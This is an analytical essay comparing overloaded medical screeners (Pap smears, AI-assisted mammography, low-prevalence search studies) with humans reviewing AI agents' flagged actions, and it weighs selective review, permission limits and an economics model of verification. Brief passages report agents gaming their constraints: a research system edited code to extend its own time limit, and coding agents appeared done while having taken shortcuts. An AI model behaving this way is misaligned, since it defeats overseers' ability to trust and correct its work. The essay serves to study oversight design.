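In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a specialist called a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cells under a microscope for any that could become cancer. US federal rules let one person screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a working day of at least eight hours, for an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories must not treat this maximum as a target, and supervisors must set a limit for each screener based on performance. Gutierrez (2016), a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, said in the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues* that the figure of 100 came from expert opinion. The limit is legally binding, but its basis is no firmer than that of radiology's voluntary guidelines.

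In 2003 and 2008 the FDA approved two systems that scan a slide before the screener does and pick out the spots most worth looking at, called fields of view. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, told a federal advisory committee that one system picks 22 fields per slide and the other 10. If all the fields look normal, the screener reports the slide as negative without examining the rest; otherwise, the screener examines the whole slide.

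The manufacturers' instructions at first allowed up to 200 slides a day on one system and 170 on the other. Inspectors then found that laboratories were miscalculating workloads, and in 2010 the FDA published a method for counting machine-assisted slides towards the limit of 100.

| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fields the machine picked | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
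| The whole slide | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| The fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A screener who never examined a whole slide could still report 200 slides a day. With the system that picks 22 fields per slide, that leaves about 6.5 seconds per field, including the time to change slides and enter results.

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slides per screener per day, counted in the FDA's way. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist who took part in some of the main workload studies, gives the example of a screener who checks 80 slides by their fields alone and examines another 20 in full as well:

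80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 40 + 30 = 70

This screener has handled 100 actual slides. If *p* is the share of slides that get a full review after the screener views the fields, the average slide counts as 0.5 + *p*, so the number of slides allowed is the limit divided by 0.5 + *p*.

| Share of slides reviewed in full | Slides allowed by the federal limit of 100 | Slides allowed by the recommended limit of 70 |
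|---|---|---|
| 20% | 143 | 100 |
| 15% | 154 | 108 |
| 3% | 189 | 132 |

Some studies have reported full-review rates as low as 3%. The formula lets screeners take on more slides when they order fewer full reviews, which is fair if the slides really are normal. But a screener who dismisses a doubtful cell also saves 4.8 minutes, so hurried work can look efficient. The society therefore recommended that screeners fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal if that is higher. It also advised against screening for more than seven hours a day.

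A company that counts how many flags its reviewers clear would create a similar incentive, because approving a doubtful command takes seconds, while investigating it may require reading the whole session.

### What happened above 100 slides a day

Elsheikh describes a review of studies comparing machine-assisted screening with screening by hand. The review counted each slide as one, however the screener examined it, and found three ranges.

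| Slides per day | Finding |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 60 | Workload did not affect accuracy |
| 60 to 103 | The machine consistently helped screeners find more high-grade abnormalities, the changes most likely to become cancer |
| More than 103 | The machine no longer helped them find more |

Those studies looked back at existing records, so they couldn't rule out other differences between busy and quiet laboratories. Two later studies, one for each machine, changed the workload deliberately. Each followed three cytotechnologists who differed in experience and natural speed. The researchers asked them to increase their output over three phases, but told them there was no minimum.

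Both studies had similar results. As workloads rose above 100 slides a day, screeners spent less time on each field and ordered fewer full reviews. They reported fewer abnormal slides and missed a larger share of abnormalities. All these changes were statistically significant.

One of the studies also found signs that screeners had become less willing to call a cell suspicious. They put fewer slides in the "uncertain" category, and a larger share of the women with uncertain slides tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Screeners apparently reserved the category for more obvious cases and passed borderline ones as normal.

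Six people is a very small sample, even if they screened many slides. The workload also rose from phase to phase, so other changes over that period could have contributed. Elsheikh worked on both studies and supports a lower limit. But the screeners were free to slow down, which people with a demanding employer may not be. Elsheikh reports that some laboratories encourage staff to meet individual "productivity expectations", which officials do not usually treat as illegal quotas.

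The most useful finding for agent oversight comes from the older studies, in which most of the missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields the machine had picked. The screeners were shown these abnormalities and overlooked them. A classifier's miss rate is therefore only a lower bound on the share of dangerous actions that get through, since a person can still approve a dangerous command after the classifier has flagged it.

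The high limits in the manufacturers' instructions came from the machines' FDA approval trials. Elsheikh points out that these trials left out the time screeners spent reading patients' histories and entering results. The researchers also calculated daily rates from hourly ones, and no screener kept up the highest rates for eight hours. A company would make the same mistake if it timed its reviewers for one good hour and multiplied by eight.

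The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 cytotechnologists. Their median time for a full manual review was close to what the limit of 100 implies. Gutierrez noted that planning for slides at the 75th percentile of review time could mean changing the limit. Like the British timings of radiologists, these figures measure how long people take, not how long they need to be accurate.

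Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones, which the imaging system would update from each screener's work over the previous two to four weeks. This would suit screeners who are naturally fast or slow, but one who started rushing would soon have lower weights and so a higher allowance. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from the timing data, which would limit the problem but not remove it.

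### New York's proposal to allow more slides

In August 2026, New York's health department proposed raising its limit on how many gynaecological slides a screener may examine in eight hours. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) gives the current limit as 80, or one slide every six minutes, and the proposed limit as 100, the same as the federal maximum.

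Under the current rules, a laboratory director can make an exception and approve up to 96 slides a day for an experienced screener with a documented record of accuracy, but must tell the department. The proposal would delete this exception because everyone's maximum would be higher than 96. Laboratory directors would still have to ensure that each screener has a personal limit and that someone reassesses it at least every six months.

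The old numbers come from the version of the state law in Justia's *Clinical Laboratories and Cytotechnologists Examining Pap Smears* (2022), which set a default limit of 80 single-slide cases a day and let the department raise it by up to 20%, to 96. The newer text, in New York State Senate's *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (2024), gives no number and requires only that any state limit be at least as strict as the federal one, so the department normally can't set a limit above 100.

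Comments on the proposal closed on 4 September 2026. In late November, the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards* web page, where the state publishes these rules, still showed no decision, and the February 2026 rules remained in force.

New York would also keep a safeguard that agent oversight often lacks, which is that someone senior must re-examine 10% of the slides each cytotechnologist has called negative. This gives the laboratory some evidence of what its screeners miss, and lets it lower the limit for anyone who misses too much. A company could likewise have a second person recheck 10% of the flagged actions its reviewers approve. In the earlier example of 100 agents, the full auto mode pipeline produces nearly 1,200 flags a day, so this would add fewer than 120 reviews, or about four hours' work at two minutes each.

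### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system decided which mammograms needed a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

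The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more, but radiologists were told to read the images first and turn on the marks only at the end. It added an extra warning to the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists were supposed to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

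| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found an increase of about 20% in cancers detected. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this increase was not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have improved as they got used to the system.

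Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

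The difference could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. But the trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, a margin the researchers set in advance, and the top of the interval is just inside it.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. It depends on both kinds of cancer:

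sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was about 338 ÷ 420 with AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Radiologists might have found many of the others at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The rise in sensitivity may therefore overstate the benefit. It is reassuring that the extra cancers did not include more of the low-grade growths most likely to be harmless.

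The trial is still much stronger evidence than the smear studies, because it assigned women to AI support at random. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. But they knew which group they were reading, and the results cover only 16 radiologists, one AI product and one brand of mammography machine. The published workload figures count readings, so they don't show how many hours the radiologists saved.

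### Why breast screening went better

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those the AI scored lowest, and the AI chose which women got a second reader. Radiologists averaged 1.15 readings per woman instead of just over two. Under auto mode, by contrast, no human reviews the actions that the classifier passes unless someone checks them later.

The single radiologist who read the lower-scoring mammograms probably found dozens of cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* retrospectively tested what appears to be the same AI software. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, about 44 of the 338 cancers had lower scores. The top score also went to only 45% of interval cancers, so if people had read only the top-scoring mammograms,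 they would not have seen more than half of those.

Researchers have tested a more drastic arrangement only in simulation. *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Danish study of more than 249,000 past mammograms. In the simulation, the AI alone cleared low-risk cases and called back high-risk ones, leaving radiologists the cases in between. Reading fell by 49.7%, and detection was slightly better than with ordinary double reading. The result is encouraging for selective review, but the radiologists had made their decisions before the simulation, so the study could not show how they would behave if they saw only the intermediate-risk cases.

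For agents, the closest equivalent to MASAI would be for one person to read every session and a second to read the riskiest 7%. At ten minutes per session, the 100 agents in the earlier example would need about 36 reviewers. This design is sensible for a small number of agents. But MASAI reduced work mainly by dropping second readings, and most companies could not do the same because few have two people reading everything their agents do.

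How people used the time they saved probably matters too. Smear screeners could use it to handle more slides, and their accuracy fell when they did, but the machines helped those who kept to between 60 and 103 slides a day. MASAI did not require radiologists to read faster, and Hernström and colleagues hope the freed time will go to more complex work with patients. In both kinds of screening, people did better with a machine's help as long as they had enough time for each case.

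The two machines also gave people different information. A smear system picks its 22 or 10 fields on every slide, even a normal one, so the screener can infer little from the selection about whether anything is wrong. MASAI's radiologists saw each woman's risk score. A score of 10 meant cancer was much more likely than usual. If the 87% figure held in Sweden, about one in 13 of the 3,800 women with that score had a cancer that screening found, compared with roughly one in 1,100 of the rest. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly to make them more alert when reading high-risk mammograms. They wanted to counter the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare things more often than common ones.

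### Missing what is rare

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect by varying how often a target appeared in a simulated baggage check.

| How often a target was present | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The volunteers weren't professional screeners, and training might protect people who search for a living. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms under fictitious names, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists. None of the radiologists reported noticing a planted case. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which is still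 very low.

Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms, half of them cancer cases, in one session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers. In ordinary work, the group had missed 30% of the same cancers, or 15 out of 50. In the later session, all six radiologists found seven of those 15 and at least one found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer had been visible but the group had not acted on them.

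The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways too. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation doesn't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think a patient's life is at stake. Interruptions or fatigue in the clinic might explain some of it. The sample is also small. With 15 misses out of 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%.

People could miss more rare targets because they see less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting something. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which uses the hit rate *H* (the share of real targets people report) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of normal cases they report):

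sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity here means the ability to tell targets from normal cases, which differs from the "sensitivity" of a screening programme. A person with a higher criterion needs stronger evidence before reporting a target.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became considerably less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from normal cases did not reliably change. Professionals showed much the same pattern as novices. The largest effects tended to come from small studies, perhaps because small studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true drop in willingness could be smaller.

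The hospital test fits this account only partly. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, so the calculated criterion is higher in the clinic (0.16) than in the laboratory (−0.28), as the theory predicts. But the calculated *d′* is lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. This difference may be due to chance or to the more difficult working conditions in the clinic. If the conditions were responsible, making dangerous items more common would not fully solve the problem.

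Raising the criterion for flagging a case can be reasonable. Someone who has seen thousands of normal mammograms is right to doubt that a faint shadow is cancer. But a higher criterion is a bad policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with cancer and would with a command that deletes a customer database.

### A queue with few real dangers

In the example of 100 agents, only about 2% of the flags from auto mode's full pipeline were real dangers. That is close to the 1% prevalence at which both Wolfe's volunteers and the hospital radiologists missed 30% of targets. If flag reviewers also missed 30%, they would approve about seven of the 24 dangerous calls that the classifier caught each day. Adding the five the classifier missed, about 12 of the day's 29 dangerous calls would get through.

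| Per day | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls flagged | 27 | 24 |
| Dangerous calls the classifier misses | 2 | 5 |
| Total let through if reviewers miss 12% | 5 | 8 |
| Total let through if reviewers miss 30% | 10 | 12 |

About one in 900 of the fast filter's flags would be a real danger. Few experiments have tested targets that rare, but Caruso and colleagues found that as targets became rarer, people kept needing more evidence before they reported one. If this effect made reviewers miss 38% of the dangerous calls instead of 30%, as many would get through with the fast filter as with the full pipeline, and the company would have hired 97 extra reviewers without stopping any more of them. A more cautious filter can therefore fail to improve safety even when there are enough people to read every flag.

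Without any filter, though, only one in 10,000 calls that reviewers see would be dangerous. The full pipeline raises that to one in 50, so besides saving time, it should make reviewers more willing to believe that a call is dangerous.

These numbers are only illustrative, because judging a command is different from searching a picture. A reviewer has to work out what the command would do and whether the user wanted it, and one who doesn't understand the command may miss the danger no matter how common dangerous commands are. Some flags will also be much easier to judge than a faint shadow on a mammogram.

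In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shifted more when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, which presumably taught them to expect nothing. Flag reviewers seldom find out for certain whether each decision was right, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much they would miss. But if a reviewer approves hundreds of commands and nobody complains, the silence may have a similar effect.

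Reviewers could also make the opposite error. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they widened the rare category as its examples became scarcer. Reviewers who did this would start blocking harmless commands, and users might then pressure the company to loosen its rules or turn the checks off.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Researchers have had little success in making people better at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to do this. Neither making people respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped. The only method that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, while giving no feedback the rest of the time. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised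 more false alarms.

For a team that reviews flags, this would mean starting a shift with a short practice set in which perhaps half the commands are dangerous. More false alarms might be acceptable than in breast screening, because a wrongly blocked command usually only delays an agent, while a false alarm in screening makes a healthy woman come back for more tests.

Planting occasional test cases in the normal queue seems a less promising way to keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that doing so did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Double reading a whole queue takes twice as many reviews, but a company could reserve it for flags on irreversible actions, much as MASAI reserved it for mammograms with the top score.

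Planted cases are still a good way to measure how much reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make their method routine, since it tests radiologists on cases with known answers. Each day, a company could plant five harmless commands that look dangerous among its nearly 1,200 flags. Within two working weeks it would have 50 results, the same number as the cancers in the hospital study, and the share of dangerous flags would rise only from about 2% to 2.5%. As in the hospital, the estimate would be rough at first and improve as results accumulated.

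Showing reviewers a risk score, as MASAI did, takes even fewer resources, and a classifier could attach one to each flag. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the second reading together, so nobody knows how much the scores contributed. Knowing that a mammogram has a low score should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms, but it also makes them more likely to dismiss a cancer that the machine has scored too low. MASAI's radiologists called back only 39% of the women the machine placed in the highest-risk group, so they didn't automatically act on high scores.

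## Whether overloaded professionals show that AI oversight is infeasible

The argument from overloaded professionals to AI agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Professionals with heavy caseloads often fail to verify what they sign.
2. AI agents take far more actions than any professional has cases.
3. Verification gets worse as volume rises.
4. Therefore, human oversight of AI agents fails.

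All three premises contain some truth, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them unless oversight means that a person checks every action.

### Testing the premises

The first premise combines two kinds of failure. The Atlanta radiologist and Cigna's doctors signed without looking, while the neuroradiologists on busy shifts still looked but verified less well and made more mistakes. Even if those neuroradiologists made major errors in 6% of examinations, the top of the range found in other research, 94% of their reports would contain no major error.

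The argument from overloaded professionals to AI oversight works only if the same cause operates in both cases, and more strongly in AI oversight. Volume may explain the neuroradiologists' extra errors, but it doesn't explain Cigna's batches, which no doctor had to read. A company that copied Cigna's process would get worthless approvals even if its agents took ten actions a day.

The second premise is true of tool calls, though the contrast is smaller than it sounds. Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic went through images faster than one busy agent makes calls. The bigger difference is how fast their numbers can grow, because a company can start another hundred agents in an afternoon, while a new radiologist needs years of training.

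The third premise could refer to each reviewer's caseload or to the total volume the system handles. The studies of radiologists and smear screeners show only that people make more mistakes when each of them has more to review. In the Swedish mammography trial, a machine selected which mammograms needed a second reader, so radiologists did far fewer readings for the same number of women and found more cancers.

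Total volume still matters, even if it never tires a single reviewer:

dangerous actions that get through = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s* × *r*)

*N* is the number of actions, *p* is the share that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous actions that the automatic check flags, and *r* is the share of flagged dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. In the earlier example of 100 agents, about 12 dangerous actions a day got through. With ten times as many agents and ten times as many reviewers, *s* and *r* could stay the same, but about 120 would get through. Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard. Hospitals tolerate a certain error rate because each scan also helps a patient, and a company could judge its agents the same way unless a single bad action might ruin it.

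### Checking every action, or being able to stop harm

If oversight means approving every action, it is infeasible for any organisation with more than a few busy agents. This follows from the number of actions and depends little on whether radiologists are overloaded. If each reviewer checked six actions an hour, the radiologists' pace for scans, 100 agents would need thousands of reviewers, even if every professional had always read reports before signing them.

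If oversight means being able to notice and stop harm, the argument also requires that nothing can bring dangerous actions to a person's attention in time. Studies of overloaded professionals can't establish this, because they can only show how well people are likely to review the actions they are given.

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures taken before or during an action to prevent failure, and "oversight" mainly for later review and for setting policy. Approving each command is a form of control. An alarm that alerts a person to unusual behaviour is a form of oversight, but it prevents harm only if the person also has some control, such as a way to stop the agent. An organisation can therefore stop approving each action and still have oversight, but it needs to keep some control over irreversible actions.

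A stop button is not enough either, because someone who doesn't know what the agent has done won't know when to press it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, lists four requirements for effective oversight. People need to know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in early enough to make a difference.

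In one example, the company Sakana AI built a system to automate scientific research. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who saw only the finished result would have had no reason to object.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The laboratory's staff examined the outputs and logs after the agents had finished, rather than watching them work, and had a clear idea of what an acceptable method looked like. The fieldwork is good evidence that finding such faults takes time and expertise. It provides little evidence of how often an ordinary supervisor would miss them, because the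 staff were specialists whose job was to look for failures.

The fieldwork gives some support to both sides. Passi and Singh accept that reviewing every action would remove much of an agent's practical value. They also warn that people who supervise without enough time or authority are blamed for failures they could not have prevented. They therefore want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight.

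### The economic case for infeasibility

A stronger case against human oversight starts from incentives instead of tired professionals. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies will often find it profitable to use agents without verifying their work. Their model gives every type of task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

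cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

The cost of automating work falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying it depends on people and on how long it takes to learn whether the work was good. A programmer sees some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. The wait is a cost in the model because whoever vouches for the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often predict the outcome.

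A company uses an agent when automating a task costs less than a person's wage. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether they meet this condition and whether the company can afford to verify the work.

| | Verification is affordable | Verification costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper than an agent | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

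The verifiable share is the share of all tasks that fall in the safe industrial zone. Correcting a web shop's tax calculation probably belongs there, because a test can show at once whether the rate is right. Deciding how the shop should price its products over the next five years may belong in the runaway risk zone, because an agent can write a persuasive plan in minutes but nobody will know for years whether it was good.

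Suppose people can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard. If agents are cheaper than people at 40% of tasks, the verifiable share is 20%, and another 20% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone. If computing power doubles, agents become cheaper at 80% of tasks, and both shares rise to 40%. After that, the verifiable share can rise only to 50%, however much computing power companies add.

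In this example, though, half of the tasks that agents do are verifiable at every stage. For that proportion to fall, either agents must move on to tasks that are harder to verify, or people must get worse at verifying. Catalini and colleagues expect people to get worse, because of what they call the "missing junior loop". People become experts partly by doing routine work, so if agents take over that work, fewer people will learn enough to check it. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their theory, but the study measured employment rather than people's ability to verify.

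### Why competition favours unverified work

A company pays the full cost of checking its agents, but other people often bear part of the harm when it doesn't. Suppose an extra hour of review costs £50 and prevents £100 of damage on average, so the review is worth doing overall. If three-quarters of the damage would fall on customers and other businesses, the company saves only £25 and so loses £25 by doing the review.

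Catalini and colleagues add that buyers often can't tell verified work from unverified work. A company that checks its agents thoroughly then has higher costs but can't show buyers the benefit, so less careful competitors can undercut it. Companies therefore have little reason to pay experts to check the work unless failure would be expensive for the companies themselves, as in healthcare or defence.

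Having AI check AI can save money, and it also gets cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues distrust this approach because a checker built like the agent may have the same blind spots. If the agent invents something plausible, the checker is likely to approve it. The company would then record more verified work while the quality of its work fell.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

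The paper contains formal proofs, but they show only what follows from its starting assumptions.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| With unlimited computing power, agents become cheaper than people at every task | Derived, assuming that cost falls in proportion to computing power |
| People who get less practice can afford to verify fewer tasks | Derived, assuming that wages stay fixed and automation reduces practice |
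| Agents end up further from what people want when automation outruns verification | The drift is assumed, and the level where it settles is derived |
| Liability, training and better monitoring tools let people verify more | Derived from the formula for the cost to verify |
| Companies verify too little when others bear part of the harm | Derived briefly in a footnote |
| Errors shared by agents and AI checkers make drift much faster | Assumed |

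"Alignment" in the model is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely agents follow what people want. It settles at this level:

alignment = human effort ÷ (human effort + drift pressure)

Drift pressure is the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify, multiplied by how quickly agents stray when nobody corrects them. If human effort and drift pressure are both 0.5, alignment settles at 0.5. If AI checkers made drift pressure ten times as strong, it would settle at about 0.09. The factor of ten is invented, because the paper says only that the penalty for shared errors is much greater than one.

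The equations also don't fully capture the warning about AI checkers. The penalty multiplies the gap, so if AI checking closed the gap, the drift would disappear however large the penalty. Catalini and colleagues explain in words that the measured gap would close but the true gap would remain, but the model has no separate measure of the true gap.

The model's most important omission for the question of overload is volume. In the model, the cost of verifying a task doesn't depend on how many times agents do it. If people can afford to verify one tax correction, a million of them count as verifiable too, even though checking them all would take far more time. Catalini and colleagues argue in their discussion that human reviewers can't keep up with agents and that this forces the verifiable share to zero, but the core model doesn't show this. As computing power grows without limit in the model,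 the share approaches what people can afford to verify, which stays above zero as long as they keep enough experience.

In one of the paper's extensions, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so verification gets more expensive as experts become more experienced. This reverses the second result in the table.

None of this makes the concern about incentives less plausible, but it means the paper is better evidence that companies will verify too little than that people can't oversee agents. Catalini and colleagues don't call oversight hopeless. They point out that people can safely use an answer without understanding how a machine found it if they can check it, as with many mathematical proofs. They expect experts to review samples and selected cases, and they recommend making companies pay for the harm their agents cause. In the example above, full liability would make the £50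 review worth buying.

### The case for selective review

Anthropic argues for selective review on the grounds that experienced users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent. It argues that requiring them to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. It advises developers to show users clearly what an agent is doing and give them simple ways to redirect it.

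This position suits a company that sells agents, since mandatory approval would slow its products. The evidence is also limited to interactive coding sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it, compare versions and review it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Experienced users may also interrupt agents more often just because they attempt harder tasks.

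Srikumar and Nguyen propose matching monitoring to risk because companies can't afford to examine everything. They compare choosing what to monitor based on engineering budgets to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. They also want an industry-wide log format, because the records of one agent's work are often spread across several companies.

Overload is again a problem at the end of this process, when a person has to judge the flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. In their example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, the reviewer must decide whether an agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. That requires knowledge of banking and the law as well as skill at clearing a queue.

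Still, the bank can limit how many flags its reviewers get by raising the threshold for a flag or running fewer agents, whereas a radiology department can't choose how many patients are ill.

Choosing which actions to review also requires a sensible ranking of their risks. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of groups of similar tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Type of call | Average risk score |
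|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit without supervision | 2.2 |

A company that sent reviewers only the calls scoring above 4 would probably miss most of the cryptocurrency trades. That might be reasonable if the trades were for a few pounds, but not if the agent had access to the company's savings. Anthropic says the scores are useful only for comparing actions. Before relying on the ranking, a company should check it against the money or data each agent can access.

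Selective review can also be too slow. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Two hours would be quick enough to reverse a bad code change, but a data exposure can't be undone once people have seen the data.

### Limiting agents to what people can review

A third answer is to limit the agents' work to what the reviewers can check. A company can run fewer agents, slow them down or give them fewer permissions. It then doesn't have to trust an automatic check to choose what people see, but it loses some of the agents' output.

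Take the 100 agents from the earlier example and suppose the company has ten reviewers.

| What a person must review | Agents the company can run | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every session, for 10 minutes | 30 | 70% |
| Every session, for 30 minutes | 10 | 90% |
| Every call, for 10 minutes | One, for a sixth of the day | More than 99% |

Few companies would accept the last row. The first row might suit a hospital or a power company, where a bad session could do a lot of damage and 30 agents may be enough.

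Slowing agents down also reduces their total output. If each of the 100 agents made one call a minute instead of six, together they would do the work of about 17 agents at full speed. But a person following one of them live would have a minute to stop a bad call, rather than the ten seconds they would have if fewer agents ran at full speed.

Limits on permissions usually reduce an agent's usefulness much less. An agent that can write emails but not send them can still do most of its work, and a person can read each email before sending it. Since irreversible calls seem to be rare, a company could give people control over those and let everything else run. In practice this is close to selective review, except that the agent has no way to send the email itself, so a classifier's mistake can't let it through.

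Manheim and Homewood explain why preset limits aren't always enough. Engineers can control a fuel pump with preset limits because they know how it works and which situations it will meet, but an agent that can use a web browser meets situations nobody has listed. They cite Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that developers should never build fully autonomous general-purpose agents because of the risks. Srikumar and Nguyen would combine limits with monitoring instead.

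Catalini and colleagues propose a flexible limit instead of a fixed number of agents:

maximum agent work = tolerable harmful work ÷ (share that goes against people's wishes × share that is unverified)

Suppose a tenth of agents' work goes against what people want and a fifth is unverified. If the two are unrelated, 2% of the work is both. A company that limits such work to two agent-days each day could run 100 agents, or 200 if it halved the unverified share. This limit gives companies a reason to improve verification, which a fixed cap on the number of agents wouldn't do. But nobody can yet measure the share that goes against people's wishes with much confidence, and a company that wants more agents has an incentive to underestimate it.

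Competition is also a problem, because a company that gives up 70% of its agents' output while its rivals give up nothing may not stay in business. Such limits are most realistic where an organisation bears most of the harm from its own mistakes, or where a regulator applies the same limit to everyone.

### Where agents are easier to oversee than professionals

Agents leave better evidence of how they worked than radiologists do. An agent's log can record every command and its result, while a radiologist's report records a conclusion but not which parts of the scan the radiologist looked at. The log helps only if the company keeps it and somebody reads it.

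A company can also rerun an agent from the same starting point. To test whether radiologists would find cancers they had previously missed, Evans and colleagues waited nine months before showing them the same mammograms. Researchers can replay an agent's decision hundreds of times in a day, changing one detail each time, as Anthropic did after its cybersecurity incidents. This lets them learn whether a mistake was a rare accident or something the agent nearly always does.

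Agents' work is also easier to pause. An agent tidying up a program can usually wait until morning for a reviewer, unlike a patient with a brain haemorrhage. People can also undo much of what agents do. Restoring an earlier version of a file takes seconds, whereas a patient whose cancer went unnoticed for a year can't recover the lost treatment time. These differences favour review after the fact, which is risky in medicine but sufficient for much of an agent's work.

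### Where agents are harder to oversee

Radiologists make partly different mistakes, so a second reader often catches what the first one missed. Many agents are copies of one model and may all make the same mistake. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions together miss only 1%, but they still miss 10% if they miss exactly the same actions. Catalini and colleagues raise this concern about AI checking AI. But a checker's mistakes depend on the information it receives as well as how it was built. One of Anthropic's monitors caught far more after researchers hid the agent's mistaken reasoning from it.

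A reviewer who finds a fault in one copy of an agent has probably found it in all of them, and the company can fix them together. But the agents may have done a lot of damage by then.

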